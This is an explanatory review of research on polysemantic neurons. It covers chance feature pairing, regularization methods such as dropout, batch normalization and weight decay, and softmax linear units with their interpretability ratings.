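In the 2023 post *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues analyzed polysemanticity that arises even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Their network is similar to the compression model of Elhage and colleagues, but has no biases and at least as many neurons *m* as features *n*. Each feature starts with a small random weight for every neuron, and the network trains on inputs that each contain exactly one feature.

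Two forces act on the weights of a feature. Representing the feature better pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, and a penalty on activations pushes each weight down by the same fixed amount, λ. If *L* is the length of the feature's list of weights, a weight of size |*w*| grows at a rate of

(1 − *L*²)|*w*| − λ

Large weights therefore grow while small ones shrink. For example, if a feature has weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and λ is 0.25, the rates are 0.08 and −0.05. As the large weights grow, *L* approaches 1 and the first term gets smaller, so more weights start to shrink. Eventually only one is left, usually the one that was largest at the start, so which neuron represents the feature depends largely on chance.

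Two features can have their largest starting weight on the same neuron. For any given pair, the probability is 1/*m*, because the second feature's strongest neuron is equally likely to be any of the *m* neurons. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that coincide is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2*m*

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is about 5, although the network has ten neurons for every feature.

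Whether such a pair persists depends on the signs of the two weights. If the signs match, each feature makes the other appear to be present. This causes errors, so training shrinks the weights until at least one of the features has to use another neuron. If the signs differ, the neuron's activation is positive for one feature and negative for the other, and the ReLU at the output can separate them. This causes no errors, so training leaves the pair in place. The signs differ half of the time, which leaves about *n*²/4*m* neurons with two features each.

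The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons was close to this prediction. About half of the pairs that coincide at the start thus stay mixed. The table applies the formulas to 256 features, and its last two rows go beyond the widths they tested:

| Neurons | Pairs that coincide at the start | Neurons that stay mixed | Share of neurons | Share of features that share a neuron |
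|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 | 25% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 16,384 | 2 | 1 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 65,536 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0004% | 0.2% |

The expected number of mixed neurons is proportional to the number of feature pairs divided by the layer's width. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of features, so the width must grow at the same rate to keep the expected number of mixed neurons constant. With *n* features, keeping that number to one or less takes about *n*²/4 neurons. This is 250,000 neurons for 1,000 features and 25 million for 10,000, so no practical layer could be wide enough to remove this kind of mixing completely.

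However, the share of mixed neurons becomes small much sooner, falling from 25% with one neuron per feature to about 6% with two. If most neurons in a layer are polysemantic even though the layer has enough neurons for its features, chance pairing of this kind can't be the main reason. Chance pairing also produces neurons with exactly two features, whereas some neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' networks responded to most features.

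*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes a remedy that takes fewer resources than widening the network. One could copy a mixed neuron, halve the output weights of both copies, add a little noise to their input weights and continue training. The copies might then diverge until each represents one of the two features. Success in a real network would not show that the mixing arose by chance, because the extra neuron would also ease any shortage of neurons. The post leaves open whether one can distinguish chance from shortage by examining only the trained network, and which of them causes most of the mixing in real networks.

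The way features share a neuron in this model wouldn't work in most MLP layers, because it requires activations that can be strongly negative. A ReLU sets negative activations to zero, and a GELU brings them close to zero. The researchers suggest that other arrangements could be equally harmless, for example if two features never occur in the same context and the network can use the context to tell them apart. In their 2024 paper, they also suggest noise inside the network as a possible cause of sharing.

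### The objection that the features never occur together

A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on the training data, in which no input contains two features. If both features of a shared neuron were present, their activations would cancel out and the network would miss both. That error would create pressure to separate the features during training. The commenter predicted that mixing would fall sharply if features occurred independently, and perhaps to zero if they were common enough and training lasted long enough.

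The respondent replied that most unrelated features very rarely occur together in practice, so the outcome should usually be the same. Two independent features that each appear in 1% of inputs coincide in one input in 10,000, and features as rare as a particular surname coincide far less often. The objection therefore seems strongest for common features. The commenter suggested varying how often features coincide and measuring the effect on the number of mixed neurons, and the respondent agreed that this would be worth testing.

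Elhage and colleagues had already studied how such relationships between features affect sharing, but only in networks with too few dimensions. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, the arrangement that survives in the model of incidental polysemanticity. Features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions. Both results agree with the commenter's reasoning, since they show that networks share dimensions where sharing causes the fewest errors.

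They also weaken the assumption, used in matching neurons across models, that two networks are unlikely to mix the same unrelated features. If training tends to combine features that never occur together, separately trained networks may end up with some of the same combinations. Elhage and colleagues warn that comparing models may not reveal polysemantic neurons for this reason. Matching should work better for excluding feature pairs that form by chance, since those would differ between networks.

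The experiments by Jermyn and colleagues partly test the objection, because their features occur independently and about eight are present at once. For 512 features and 1,024 neurons, the formula for chance pairs gives about 64 neurons with two features each, which would leave about 128 features without a neuron of their own. In the network described above, at most four features lacked a fully clean neuron. This is what the commenter predicted, but the two set-ups differ in other ways. The hidden neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' network have a ReLU, so they can't use negative activations for a second feature. Independent features also don't guarantee clean neurons, since networks trained at lower learning rates had mostly mixed ones.

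Features that often occur together can also cause a different kind of mixing. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features always occur together and the network has room for only one, it may represent their sum. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives a related result for sparse autoencoders, in which theory attributes mixed units to features that are often present at the same time, whether or not they are correlated. For instance, two independent features that are each present on half of all inputs are uncorrelated but coincide on a quarter of them. This result concerns networks that must keep the number of active units low, so it may not apply to ordinary MLP layers. If it does, making features coincide more often could remove the pairs that arise by chance but create other mixed neurons.

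## Dropout, normalization and other regularization

Regularization methods change training so that a network performs better on data it hasn't seen. Some also change how features line up with neurons, even when network size stays the same and accuracy barely changes. In image networks, training with batch normalization, or with dropout on the layer being measured, reduces the number of neurons that match a nameable concept. In toy models, dropout usually reduces superposition, and weight decay largely determines how much of it there is. None of these experiments examined the MLP neurons of a language model.

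### Two predictions about dropout

At each training step, dropout sets each neuron's activation to zero with probability *p*. After training, the network uses all its neurons. In convolutional networks, a variant called channel dropout sets whole channels to zero.

One prediction is that dropout spreads features over more neurons. At a dropout rate of 0.2, a feature represented by one neuron disappears from a fifth of training examples, while a feature copied across three neurons disappears from only 0.8%. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats a layer as a code that carries information through a noisy channel. Dropout erases part of the message, so the network needs redundancy to preserve it. The neurons holding the copies need not be polysemantic, since all three can respond only to that feature. But copies use up neurons,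 so in a narrow layer they may force features to share neurons.

The opposite prediction is that dropout discourages features from sharing neurons. *Superposition and Dropout* points out that if a feature occupies *n* neurons and the dropout rate is *p*, the chance that none of them is dropped is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.2, this is 80% for one neuron and 33% for five. However, this calculation counts every disturbance equally, although losing one of five neurons does less damage than losing the only one.

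Interference is a better reason to expect polysemanticity to do harm under dropout. Suppose two neurons store features *a* and *b* in rotated form, as (*a* − *b*)/√2 and (*a* + *b*)/√2. If only *a* is present, with value 1, both neurons hold 0.71. When dropout removes the first neuron, rotating back gives 0.5 for both features, so *b* wrongly seems to be present. If each feature had its own neuron, dropout could delete *a* without making *b* appear.

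In this example, the two effects almost cancel. The expected squared error is *p* for both arrangements. A ReLU on the output lowers it by *p*(1 − *p*)/4 for the rotated features, because it removes the incorrect negative value of *b* that appears when dropout removes the second neuron. At *p* = 0.5, the error with the ReLU is 0.44 with rotation and 0.5 without. Whether dropout increases or decreases polysemanticity may therefore depend on details of the network.

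### Dropout in toy models

*Superposition and Dropout* added dropout to the compression model of Elhage and colleagues. With five very rare features and two hidden neurons, the original model represents all five as a regular pentagon. With dropout, it never stored more than two pairs of features, and the features in each pair pointed in opposite directions along a neuron's axis. Both neurons were still polysemantic, but each responded to two features instead of four or five.

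In a larger model, with 20 features and five hidden neurons, dropout again reduced superposition when features were rare. When features were common and differed in importance, it slightly increased superposition, because the model weakly represented some features that it would otherwise have ignored. Dropout also made the reconstructions worse, but superposition seems unlikely to have fallen only because the model had learned less. A model without dropout that was no better at reconstruction still had much more superposition.

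Another post, *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output model*, examines which directions the features point in. Nothing in the compression model favours the neurons' axes, and without dropout the features pointed in all directions equally often. At low dropout rates they tended to point away from the axes, and at rates above about 50% they lined up with them. The effect was weak or absent when features were common. The rotated example could explain why features point away from the axes at low rates, but not why they line up with them at high rates, because rotation has the lower error at every rate.

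*Superposition as Lossy Compression* suggests a way to reconcile the two predictions. The researchers trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three tasks, each requiring the network to tell whether four bits contained an odd number of ones. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9, the estimated number of features fell steadily, by up to half. The researchers propose that with dropout, each feature takes up several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features, so the network discards the less essential ones.

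Suppose a layer has 12 neurons and dropout makes each feature occupy three of them. If two features share each neuron, the layer can hold eight features. That is fewer features than neurons, yet every neuron would be polysemantic. Dropout could therefore reduce superposition and increase polysemanticity at the same time. Narrow networks lost features much more sharply than wide ones, as one would expect if redundant copies of features use up limited space. But the feature count is an estimate for the whole layer, so it doesn't show whether individual neurons became more polysemantic.

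### Dropout in image networks

The standard AlexNet uses dropout only in its fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional ones. Bau and colleagues trained it without dropout and found that its scene-recognition accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 50.0% with dropout, and that its fifth convolutional layer had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Three networks trained with dropout from different random initial weights had similar numbers of detectors, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

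In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) applied dropout to the fifth layer itself, dropping half of its channels at each training step. This had a much larger effect. Far fewer of the layer's neurons matched a concept, and accuracy was 2% lower.

They also switched off neurons one at a time and recorded the largest fall in accuracy on any single class. In the ordinary network, switching off a neuron that detects beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. More than half of the neurons in the fifth layer caused a fall of over 10% for some class. With dropout on that layer, the largest fall was smaller for every neuron, which suggests that information about each class was spread more widely. In the fourth layer, which had no dropout, the falls became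 larger. Dropout on one layer can therefore change how specialised the neurons in another layer are, and so alter how specialisation varies with depth.

These results support the prediction that dropout spreads features across neurons. They seem to contradict the toy models, in which high dropout rates aligned features with neurons. The difference may arise because the toy models have no nonlinearity on their hidden layer, so there is no existing alignment for dropout to destroy. In AlexNet, the ReLU has probably already aligned many features with neurons.

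The pressure to spread features also seems limited, with dropout apparently encouraging only as many copies as a network needs to withstand it. Morcos and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, then switched off more and more neurons. Accuracy on the training data hardly fell until the share of neurons switched off reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, accuracy fell quickly in networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised. In networks trained on correct labels, the dropout rate made little difference to how well they tolerated losing neurons.

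### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales each neuron's values across a batch of training examples to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. It differs from LayerNorm, which rescales the values of all neurons for a single input.

When Bau and colleagues added batch normalization to every convolutional layer of AlexNet, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the neurons matched far fewer concepts. They suggest that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its features during training. Randomly rotating AlexNet's fifth layer had also removed most of the matches without removing any information.

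The researchers offered this explanation as an intuition and didn't test it. Batch normalization rescales each neuron separately, so it does not itself rotate anything. Another possibility is that batch normalization makes neurons fire too often. A neuron that detects a rare feature should be inactive on most inputs, which usually requires a negative bias. Batch normalization cancels this bias by centring the values on zero, so the network has to learn a negative shift instead. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, neurons that started with strongly negative biases were more likely to end up monosemantic.

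Class selectivity also falls with batch normalization. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without it, and found that many neurons in the networks without it responded mainly to one class. Batch normalization substantially reduced this selectivity but increased the neurons' mutual information with the classes, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the class of a picture, even if that information concerns several classes. It also made the networks more robust to the loss of neurons. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that switching off single neurons reduced accuracy on individual classes less in all the layers to which they had added batch normalization.

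Neither result proves that the neurons are more polysemantic, since a neuron with a single meaning can have low class selectivity or match no label. The evidence also comes only from image networks.

Batch normalization complicates comparisons between architectures. ResNets use it and the original AlexNet does not, so a difference between their neurons may be unrelated to depth or width.

### Penalties on activations

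An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute activations, multiplied by a constant λ, to the loss. It favours features that occupy a single neuron. For example, a feature with a vector of length 1 adds 1 to the sum if one neuron has an activation of 1, but 2 if four neurons each have an activation of 0.5. The sum of the squared activations is 1 in both cases, so penalizing it would not favour a single neuron.

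The same pressure can keep two features on one neuron, however many other neurons are unused. In the model from *Incidental polysemanticity*, two features can share a neuron without causing errors if one makes it positive and the other makes it negative. To move to an unused neuron, one feature would have to use both neurons for a while. Halfway through the move, it would have an activation of 0.71 on each and add 1.41 to the penalized sum instead of 1, so the penalty prevents the move.

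A commenter asked why the L1 penalty was necessary, since they expected every neuron to be even more mixed without it. The respondent agreed that every neuron would then have some weight for every feature, but argued that individual neurons would no longer be meaningful units, because nothing in the model would favor their axes over any other directions. In this model, the L1 penalty therefore makes individual neurons meaningful and removes most of the mixing, but it also preserves some pairs that arose by chance.

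The post notes that L1 penalties on activations are not very common and are not the main reason features line up with neurons in modern networks. A nonlinearity or LayerNorm might make neurons compete for features in a similar way, but the researchers had not tested this.

### Noise and its shape

Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. Like an L1 penalty, noise can favor representing a feature with one neuron over many, depending on how the noise is distributed. If every neuron receives independent, normally distributed noise of the same strength, the noise is equally strong in every direction, so a feature picks up the same amount of noise however many neurons represent it.

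Other noise distributions favour some directions. Suppose the noise always adds or subtracts exactly 1, and the next layer responds only to signals above 1.5. If the next layer reads a feature from one neuron, noise alone never triggers a false signal. If it reads the feature from a hundred neurons with a weight of 0.1 each, so that the weight vector still has length 1, the combined noise is nearly normally distributed and exceeds 1.5 about 7% of the time. This kind of noise therefore favours keeping each feature on one neuron.

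Normally distributed noise can also produce specialised neurons if it passes through a ReLU. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons to restore CIFAR-10 pictures after adding such noise to the input. A ReLU blocks noise as long as the neuron stays well below its threshold of zero. If a neuron is at distance *t* from the threshold, and the noise that reaches it has standard deviation *s*, the noise raises its average activation by

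∫ (*x* − *t*) *N*(*x*; 0, *s*) d*x*, taken from *t* to infinity

Here *N* is the normal distribution. With *s* = 1, the average rise is 0.40 at the threshold, 0.08 at a distance of 1, and 0.0004 at a distance of 3. It is therefore best for a neuron to be far from the threshold, on either side. It helps for a neuron to respond strongly to one distinctive pattern and ignore the rest of the input. Larger weights don't help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal. Neurons with similar weights also receive similar noise, so their errors add up, which encourages different neurons to detect different patterns.

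The trained networks behaved as this analysis predicts. As Bricken and colleagues increased the noise, the neurons' biases became more negative and fewer neurons fired for each image, up to a point. Many neurons became edge detectors similar to those in the visual cortex. Every neuron fired for at least some images, whereas networks trained with an L1 penalty often contain many neurons that never fire. The neurons stayed sparse when the researchers removed the noise and continued training, and the earlier noise lastingly reduced performance only at the highest levels.

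Bricken and colleagues suggest that training with noise might reduce polysemanticity. However, a neuron that rarely fires can still respond to two rare features, so sparse activations don't rule out polysemanticity.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. A layer keeps representing a feature only if training offsets this shrinkage, so rare features should disappear first and superposition should decrease.

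Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used this effect to control superposition in a version of the compression model. They trained networks with up to 10,240 features and far fewer dimensions, in which some features were much more common than others. To produce strong superposition, they used negative weight decay, which pulled each feature's vector towards a length of 1. They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 0.5. With large positive decay, the number of represented features was close to *m*, the number of dimensions, while with negative decay the network represented nearly all the features.

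How much the loss fell with width depended on which of these solutions the network had learned. With weak superposition, the error comes from features that the network leaves out. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/*m*^(α − 1). With strong superposition, the error comes from overlap between features. Typical squared overlaps are proportional to 1/*m*, so the loss is too, unless the frequencies are very unequal. The table shows the expected effects for α = 1.2:

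| | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Positive | Negative |
| Main source of error | Missing features | Overlapping features |
| What extra width does | Adds features | Reduces overlap |
| Fall in loss when width doubles | 13% | 50% |

In this model, weight decay therefore determines the effect of extra width. At the same width, networks with strong superposition also had a lower loss than networks with cleaner representations.

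Liu and colleagues then examined language models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and compared the tokens' vectors in the output matrix. The average squared overlap between vectors fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the width of the residual stream. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/*m*^(0.91 ± 0.04). Both results resemble those of the toy model under strong superposition.

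But the number of layers grows along with width in these families, so width may not account for the whole fall in loss. Language models also reach strong superposition without negative weight decay. Liu and colleagues didn't investigate why, but suggest that the way language models calculate their loss may encourage it. The effect of weight decay in the toy model may therefore not carry over to language models. Neither the toy model's hidden layer nor the residual stream has a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate, so the study doesn't show whether weight decay makes MLP neurons less polysemantic.

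### Penalties on class selectivity

Regularization can also target the behaviour of individual neurons. Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's class selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on it. In their networks for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from switching a neuron off was only 0.095. Zhou and colleagues later showed that this depends on how damage is measured. Selective neurons, such as the bed detector, tend to matter for a few classes, so switching one off hardly affects overall accuracy.

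Switching off a neuron in a trained network also doesn't show whether the network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding −α times the average selectivity to the loss, so that a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Discouraging it had little effect on accuracy, and in one network even improved it:

| Network and dataset | Average selectivity without penalty | With penalty | Change in accuracy |
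|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | higher than in ResNet20 | one fifth as high | −0.5 points |

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward had a significant effect, and a large one lowered accuracy from 52% to about 25%. Most neurons still fired on at least 80% of inputs after accuracy had dropped, so they hadn't become selective simply by no longer firing.

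Leavitt and Morcos also compared networks using a similarity measure that ignores rotations, to check whether the penalty had merely rotated selectivity away from individual neurons. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so the penalty had changed more than the orientation of their features.

These results don't show that polysemantic neurons improve accuracy. A network could satisfy the penalty by mixing unrelated classes in each neuron, or by using monosemantic neurons for features that many classes share, such as curves or textures. To tell which happened, researchers would need to measure what the neurons respond to with and without the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos tested only image classifiers, and note that other tasks and more natural datasets might give different results.

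## Softmax linear units: cleaner neurons and hidden features

Changing a language model's activation function can make many more of its neurons look monosemantic without making the model worse. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function designed for this purpose. Raters could quickly explain about 60% of the neurons, compared with about 35% in ordinary models of the same size. The benefit appeared smaller in the largest model, but the sample was too small to be sure. Some of the improvement may be superficial, because the SoLU models seem to keep other features in weak activations that the raters did not see.

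### How SoLU favours single neurons

Many transformers use the activation function GELU, which is approximately *x* · sigmoid(1.7*x*). The sigmoid is a fraction between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own input *x*. SoLU replaces it with a softmax, which depends on the inputs to the whole layer:

SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · e^(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*x*ⱼ)

The softmax fractions add up to 1 across the layer, so a neuron with a large input takes most of the total and leaves little for the others. The table compares the two functions in a layer of four neurons:

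| Inputs | After GELU | After SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (1.94, 1.94, 1.94, 1.94) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |

The first two input vectors both have length 4. GELU hardly shortens either of them. SoLU leaves the first almost unchanged but shortens the second from 4 to 1, so a feature loses most of its strength if the network spreads it over four neurons. In the third row, SoLU almost eliminates the small values because of the two large ones.

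Elhage and colleagues expected three properties of SoLU to reduce polysemanticity: active neurons suppress others, few neurons end up far from zero, and doubling a neuron's input more than doubles its output. ReLU already produces exact zeros, which Voita and colleagues consider inherently interpretable.

### The cost of SoLU and an added LayerNorm

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater in larger models. Applying a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, inside the MLP layer, eliminated this drop. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the layer's values and divides the results by their standard deviation. It then usually applies a learned scale and shift, which the examples below leave out.

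The researchers trained pairs of models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters, which differed only in the activation function and the extra LayerNorm. At every size, the SoLU model's loss matched that of an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large. Results on seven sets of language tasks were also similar overall, although SoLU models did better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. SoLU models took less than 1% longer to train. The training settings hadn't been tuned for SoLU, so these results may slightly understate its performance.

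One would expect a large performance loss without LayerNorm if models benefit from superposition and SoLU prevents it. But SoLU also makes activations very small when no neuron's input is much larger than the others. If every neuron in a layer has an input of 1, each output is 0.25 with four neurons but only about 0.0002 with 4,096. Larger models have wider layers, so this shrinkage could also explain why they lost more performance. The researchers originally added LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations, and the recovery in performance could be due to that correction alone.

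### How features can pass through LayerNorm

Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that LayerNorm also allows superposition to return. If a feature is spread over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1), SoLU shrinks it to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). These values have a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives (1, −1, 1, −1) again. The recovery is exact only because the example is symmetrical, but LayerNorm enlarges any pattern of weak activations when nothing stronger is present.

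The softmax denominator has no effect on what the rest of the network receives, because SoLU divides all the values in a layer by the same sum and LayerNorm cancels any factor they share. A network that computed *x* · e^*x* and then applied LayerNorm would behave identically. The denominator changes only the activations before LayerNorm, which are the ones the researchers tried to interpret.

Features still have a reason to align with neurons, because *x* · e^*x* grows so steeply. Its value is about 15 at an input of 2 and 218 at an input of 4. The researchers propose that this creates two tiers of features. Those with their own neuron dominate whenever they are present, while those spread over many neurons have a large effect only when no feature of the first kind is active. A layer of five neurons shows how this could work. The first neuron has its own feature, and a second feature is spread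 over the other four:

| Features present | Inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread feature only | (0, 1, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0.38, −0.05, 0.38, −0.05) | (−0.64, 1.22, −0.90, 1.22, −0.90) |
| Both | (4, 1, −1, 1, −1) | (3.59, 0.04, −0.01, 0.04, −0.01) | (2.00, −0.48, −0.52, −0.48, −0.52) |

The spread feature appears as a difference between neighbouring neurons. After LayerNorm, this difference is 2.1 when the feature is active alone and 0.04 when the first neuron is also active.

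To look for such hidden features, the researchers compared text that activated neurons to different degrees, before and after LayerNorm. Neurons that had seemed to have a clear meaning responded to much more unrelated text after LayerNorm, especially at weak activations. One researcher checked this more carefully for a neuron that fires for "left" and "right", particularly when the words describe body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, examples that did not fit were much more common after LayerNorm than before.

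This is what one would expect if features were hidden in weak activations, but the evidence is limited. The researcher examined only one neuron in this way and knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after. LayerNorm would also enlarge meaningless noise. To show that the weak activations carry features the model needs, one would have to remove them and measure the effect on its predictions.

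Nanda (2023), who co-wrote the SoLU paper, suggested tests of this kind in *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open research problems. One was to look for neurons that are weakly active before LayerNorm but strongly affect the output. Another was to look for tokens on which an MLP layer has a large effect although no single neuron does.

In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) tried these tests on a one-layer SoLU model during a hackathon. They took the weakest 10% of activations before LayerNorm, removed the same neurons' values after it, and measured the change in loss. They found no distinct group of weak activations with unusually large effects. They also found that LayerNorm did not enlarge activations more at positions where the layer mattered but no neuron was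 prominent.

"Softmax Linear Units" treats the question as unresolved and warns that its results had not been carefully checked. The first test could also miss the features it was meant to find. If a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, each neuron contributes very little, so no single weak activation would have an unusually large effect.

Another experiment suggests that SoLU models may represent less information internally than GELU models, even though they perform as well. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the lower layers of one small model to the upper layers of another and trained only a linear map between the two parts. The loss was higher when the lower layers came from a SoLU model and the upper layers from a GELU model than the other way round. This held for three- and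 four-layer models, wherever the researchers joined them.

Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of hidden layers. If so, LayerNorm may restore only some of the superposition that SoLU prevents. But SoLU models were also easier to join to copies of themselves than GELU models were. The upper layers of a SoLU model may be less sensitive to changes in their input, which could account for part of the asymmetry.

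### The blinded ratings

Elhage and colleagues drew 60 neurons at random from each of ten models, an ordinary one and a SoLU one at each of five sizes. Three of the researchers, who didn't know which model a neuron came from, spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

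The paper gives the rates but not their margins of error. The last column below estimates the range in which the true gap probably lies, using the usual formula for comparing two proportions:

| Models | Ordinary | SoLU | Gap in points | 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One size with 1–40 layers | about 35% | about 60% | 25 | 8 to 42 |
| All four sizes with 1–40 layers | about 35% | about 60% | 25 | 16 to 34 |
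| 64 layers | 33% | 42% | 9 | −8 to 26 |

In models with up to 40 layers (about 12 billion parameters), the improvement is much too large and consistent to be due to chance. In the 64-layer model (50 billion parameters), the rates correspond to 25 neurons out of 60 with SoLU and 20 out of 60 without. This gap is about 8 percentage points, and its standard error is √(0.33 × 0.67/60 + 0.42 × 0.58/60), or about 9 points, so a gap this large would often occur by chance.

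The ratings also don't establish that SoLU helps less in the largest model. The gap there is 16 points smaller than in the other models, but that difference has a standard error of about 10 points. The drop in the SoLU models' own rate, from about 60% to 42%, is harder to attribute to chance.

"Softmax Linear Units" suggests that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are hard to recognise in two minutes. If that were the whole explanation, the rate should also have fallen in the ordinary 64-layer model, but it stayed at about a third. The paper also suggests that something about deep models or their training weakens SoLU's effect.

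To train the larger models on many processors, the researchers split each MLP layer into blocks and applied the softmax and LayerNorm within each block, so neurons in different blocks didn't compete. This could also have made the larger models' neurons more or less interpretable than the smaller models', but it made no substantial difference in informal tests.

Part of the improvement may come from the extra LayerNorm rather than SoLU. A 16-layer model trained with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU had a rate about halfway between those of the other two 16-layer models. With 60 neurons, a rate of 47% has a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 60%. LayerNorm could therefore account for anywhere from none to all of the improvement.

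### What the raters could not see

The three raters agreed that about 60% of SoLU neurons were interpretable, but one accepted only about 20% of ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%. When they discussed this afterwards, they found that the stricter rater was less willing to ignore weak activations.

This disagreement may show how SoLU improves the ratings. Softmax nearly erases weak activations when another neuron is strongly active, so the raters had fewer of them to object to. Softmax also affects which passages count as a neuron's top examples, because a SoLU neuron reaches its highest values when it dominates the layer. Its main feature is probably clear in those passages. But the network uses the activations after LayerNorm, where unrelated responses are more common, so the ratings could exaggerate how much cleaner the neurons are at that point.

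Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying that they no longer considered this measure a good guide to designing monosemantic models. They had hoped that a neuron with a single meaning at strong activations would usually have a single meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for models designed to have clean strong activations.

The ratings show that SoLU gives many more neurons a recognisable main feature, but they do not show that these neurons respond only to that feature. Many mixed neurons in the toy models with rare features would also have passed this test.

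### Ordinary neurons at different sizes

In this experiment, the ordinary models' rate stayed close to 35% from the one-layer model to the 64-layer model, although the largest has thousands of times as many parameters as the smallest. Zimmermann and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit of scale in image models. OpenAI's automated explanations, by contrast, got worse as language models grew.

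With 60 neurons per model, however, the experiment could easily have missed a 10-point change between two sizes. A flat rate is also little evidence of how much mixing occurs at weak activations. If larger models had cleaner strong activations but more interference among weak ones, or the reverse, the ratings would show only the change in strong activations.

The result is also consistent with larger models using extra neurons for extra features. Elhage and colleagues noticed several cases of neuron splitting, like those Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia. A small model may have one neuron for hexadecimal numbers, which use the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f, while a larger model has separate neurons for particular characters, such as "3" in hexadecimal. Similarly, a single neuron for German tokens that look English split into neurons for specific tokens, such as "die" in German.

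Splitting can lower the scores of probes with fixed labels, but it doesn't necessarily change these ratings, because raters would probably call both the broad neuron and the narrow ones interpretable. Splitting also means that a model can grow without becoming less polysemantic. If a feature that already has its own neuron splits into 16 features with one neuron each, it takes up 15 more neurons, which are then unavailable to features that share neurons.

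The researchers found these cases while exploring the models. They didn't count them or report whether splitting is more common in some layers than in others.

### The jobs of early, middle and late layers

The researchers also explored SoLU models by hand and found that neurons at different depths tended to do different jobs:

| Layers | Typical job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Combining tokens into words and phrases | Fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending" |
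| Middle | Representing abstract ideas | Fires on numbers only when they count people |
| Late | Splitting words back into tokens | Fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, to write "stragglers" |

Early neurons also distinguish uses of the same token. Three neurons fire for "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none fires for the English word. Others respond to the character "<" in Python code, in web pages or in chat logs. The middle layers are more varied, with neurons for famous people, geographical regions and the columns of plain-text tables, among other things.

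Early and late neurons often mirror each other. An early neuron may respond to a word made up of several tokens, while a late one helps the model produce such a word. These late neurons act like extra vocabulary items that are available only after certain tokens.

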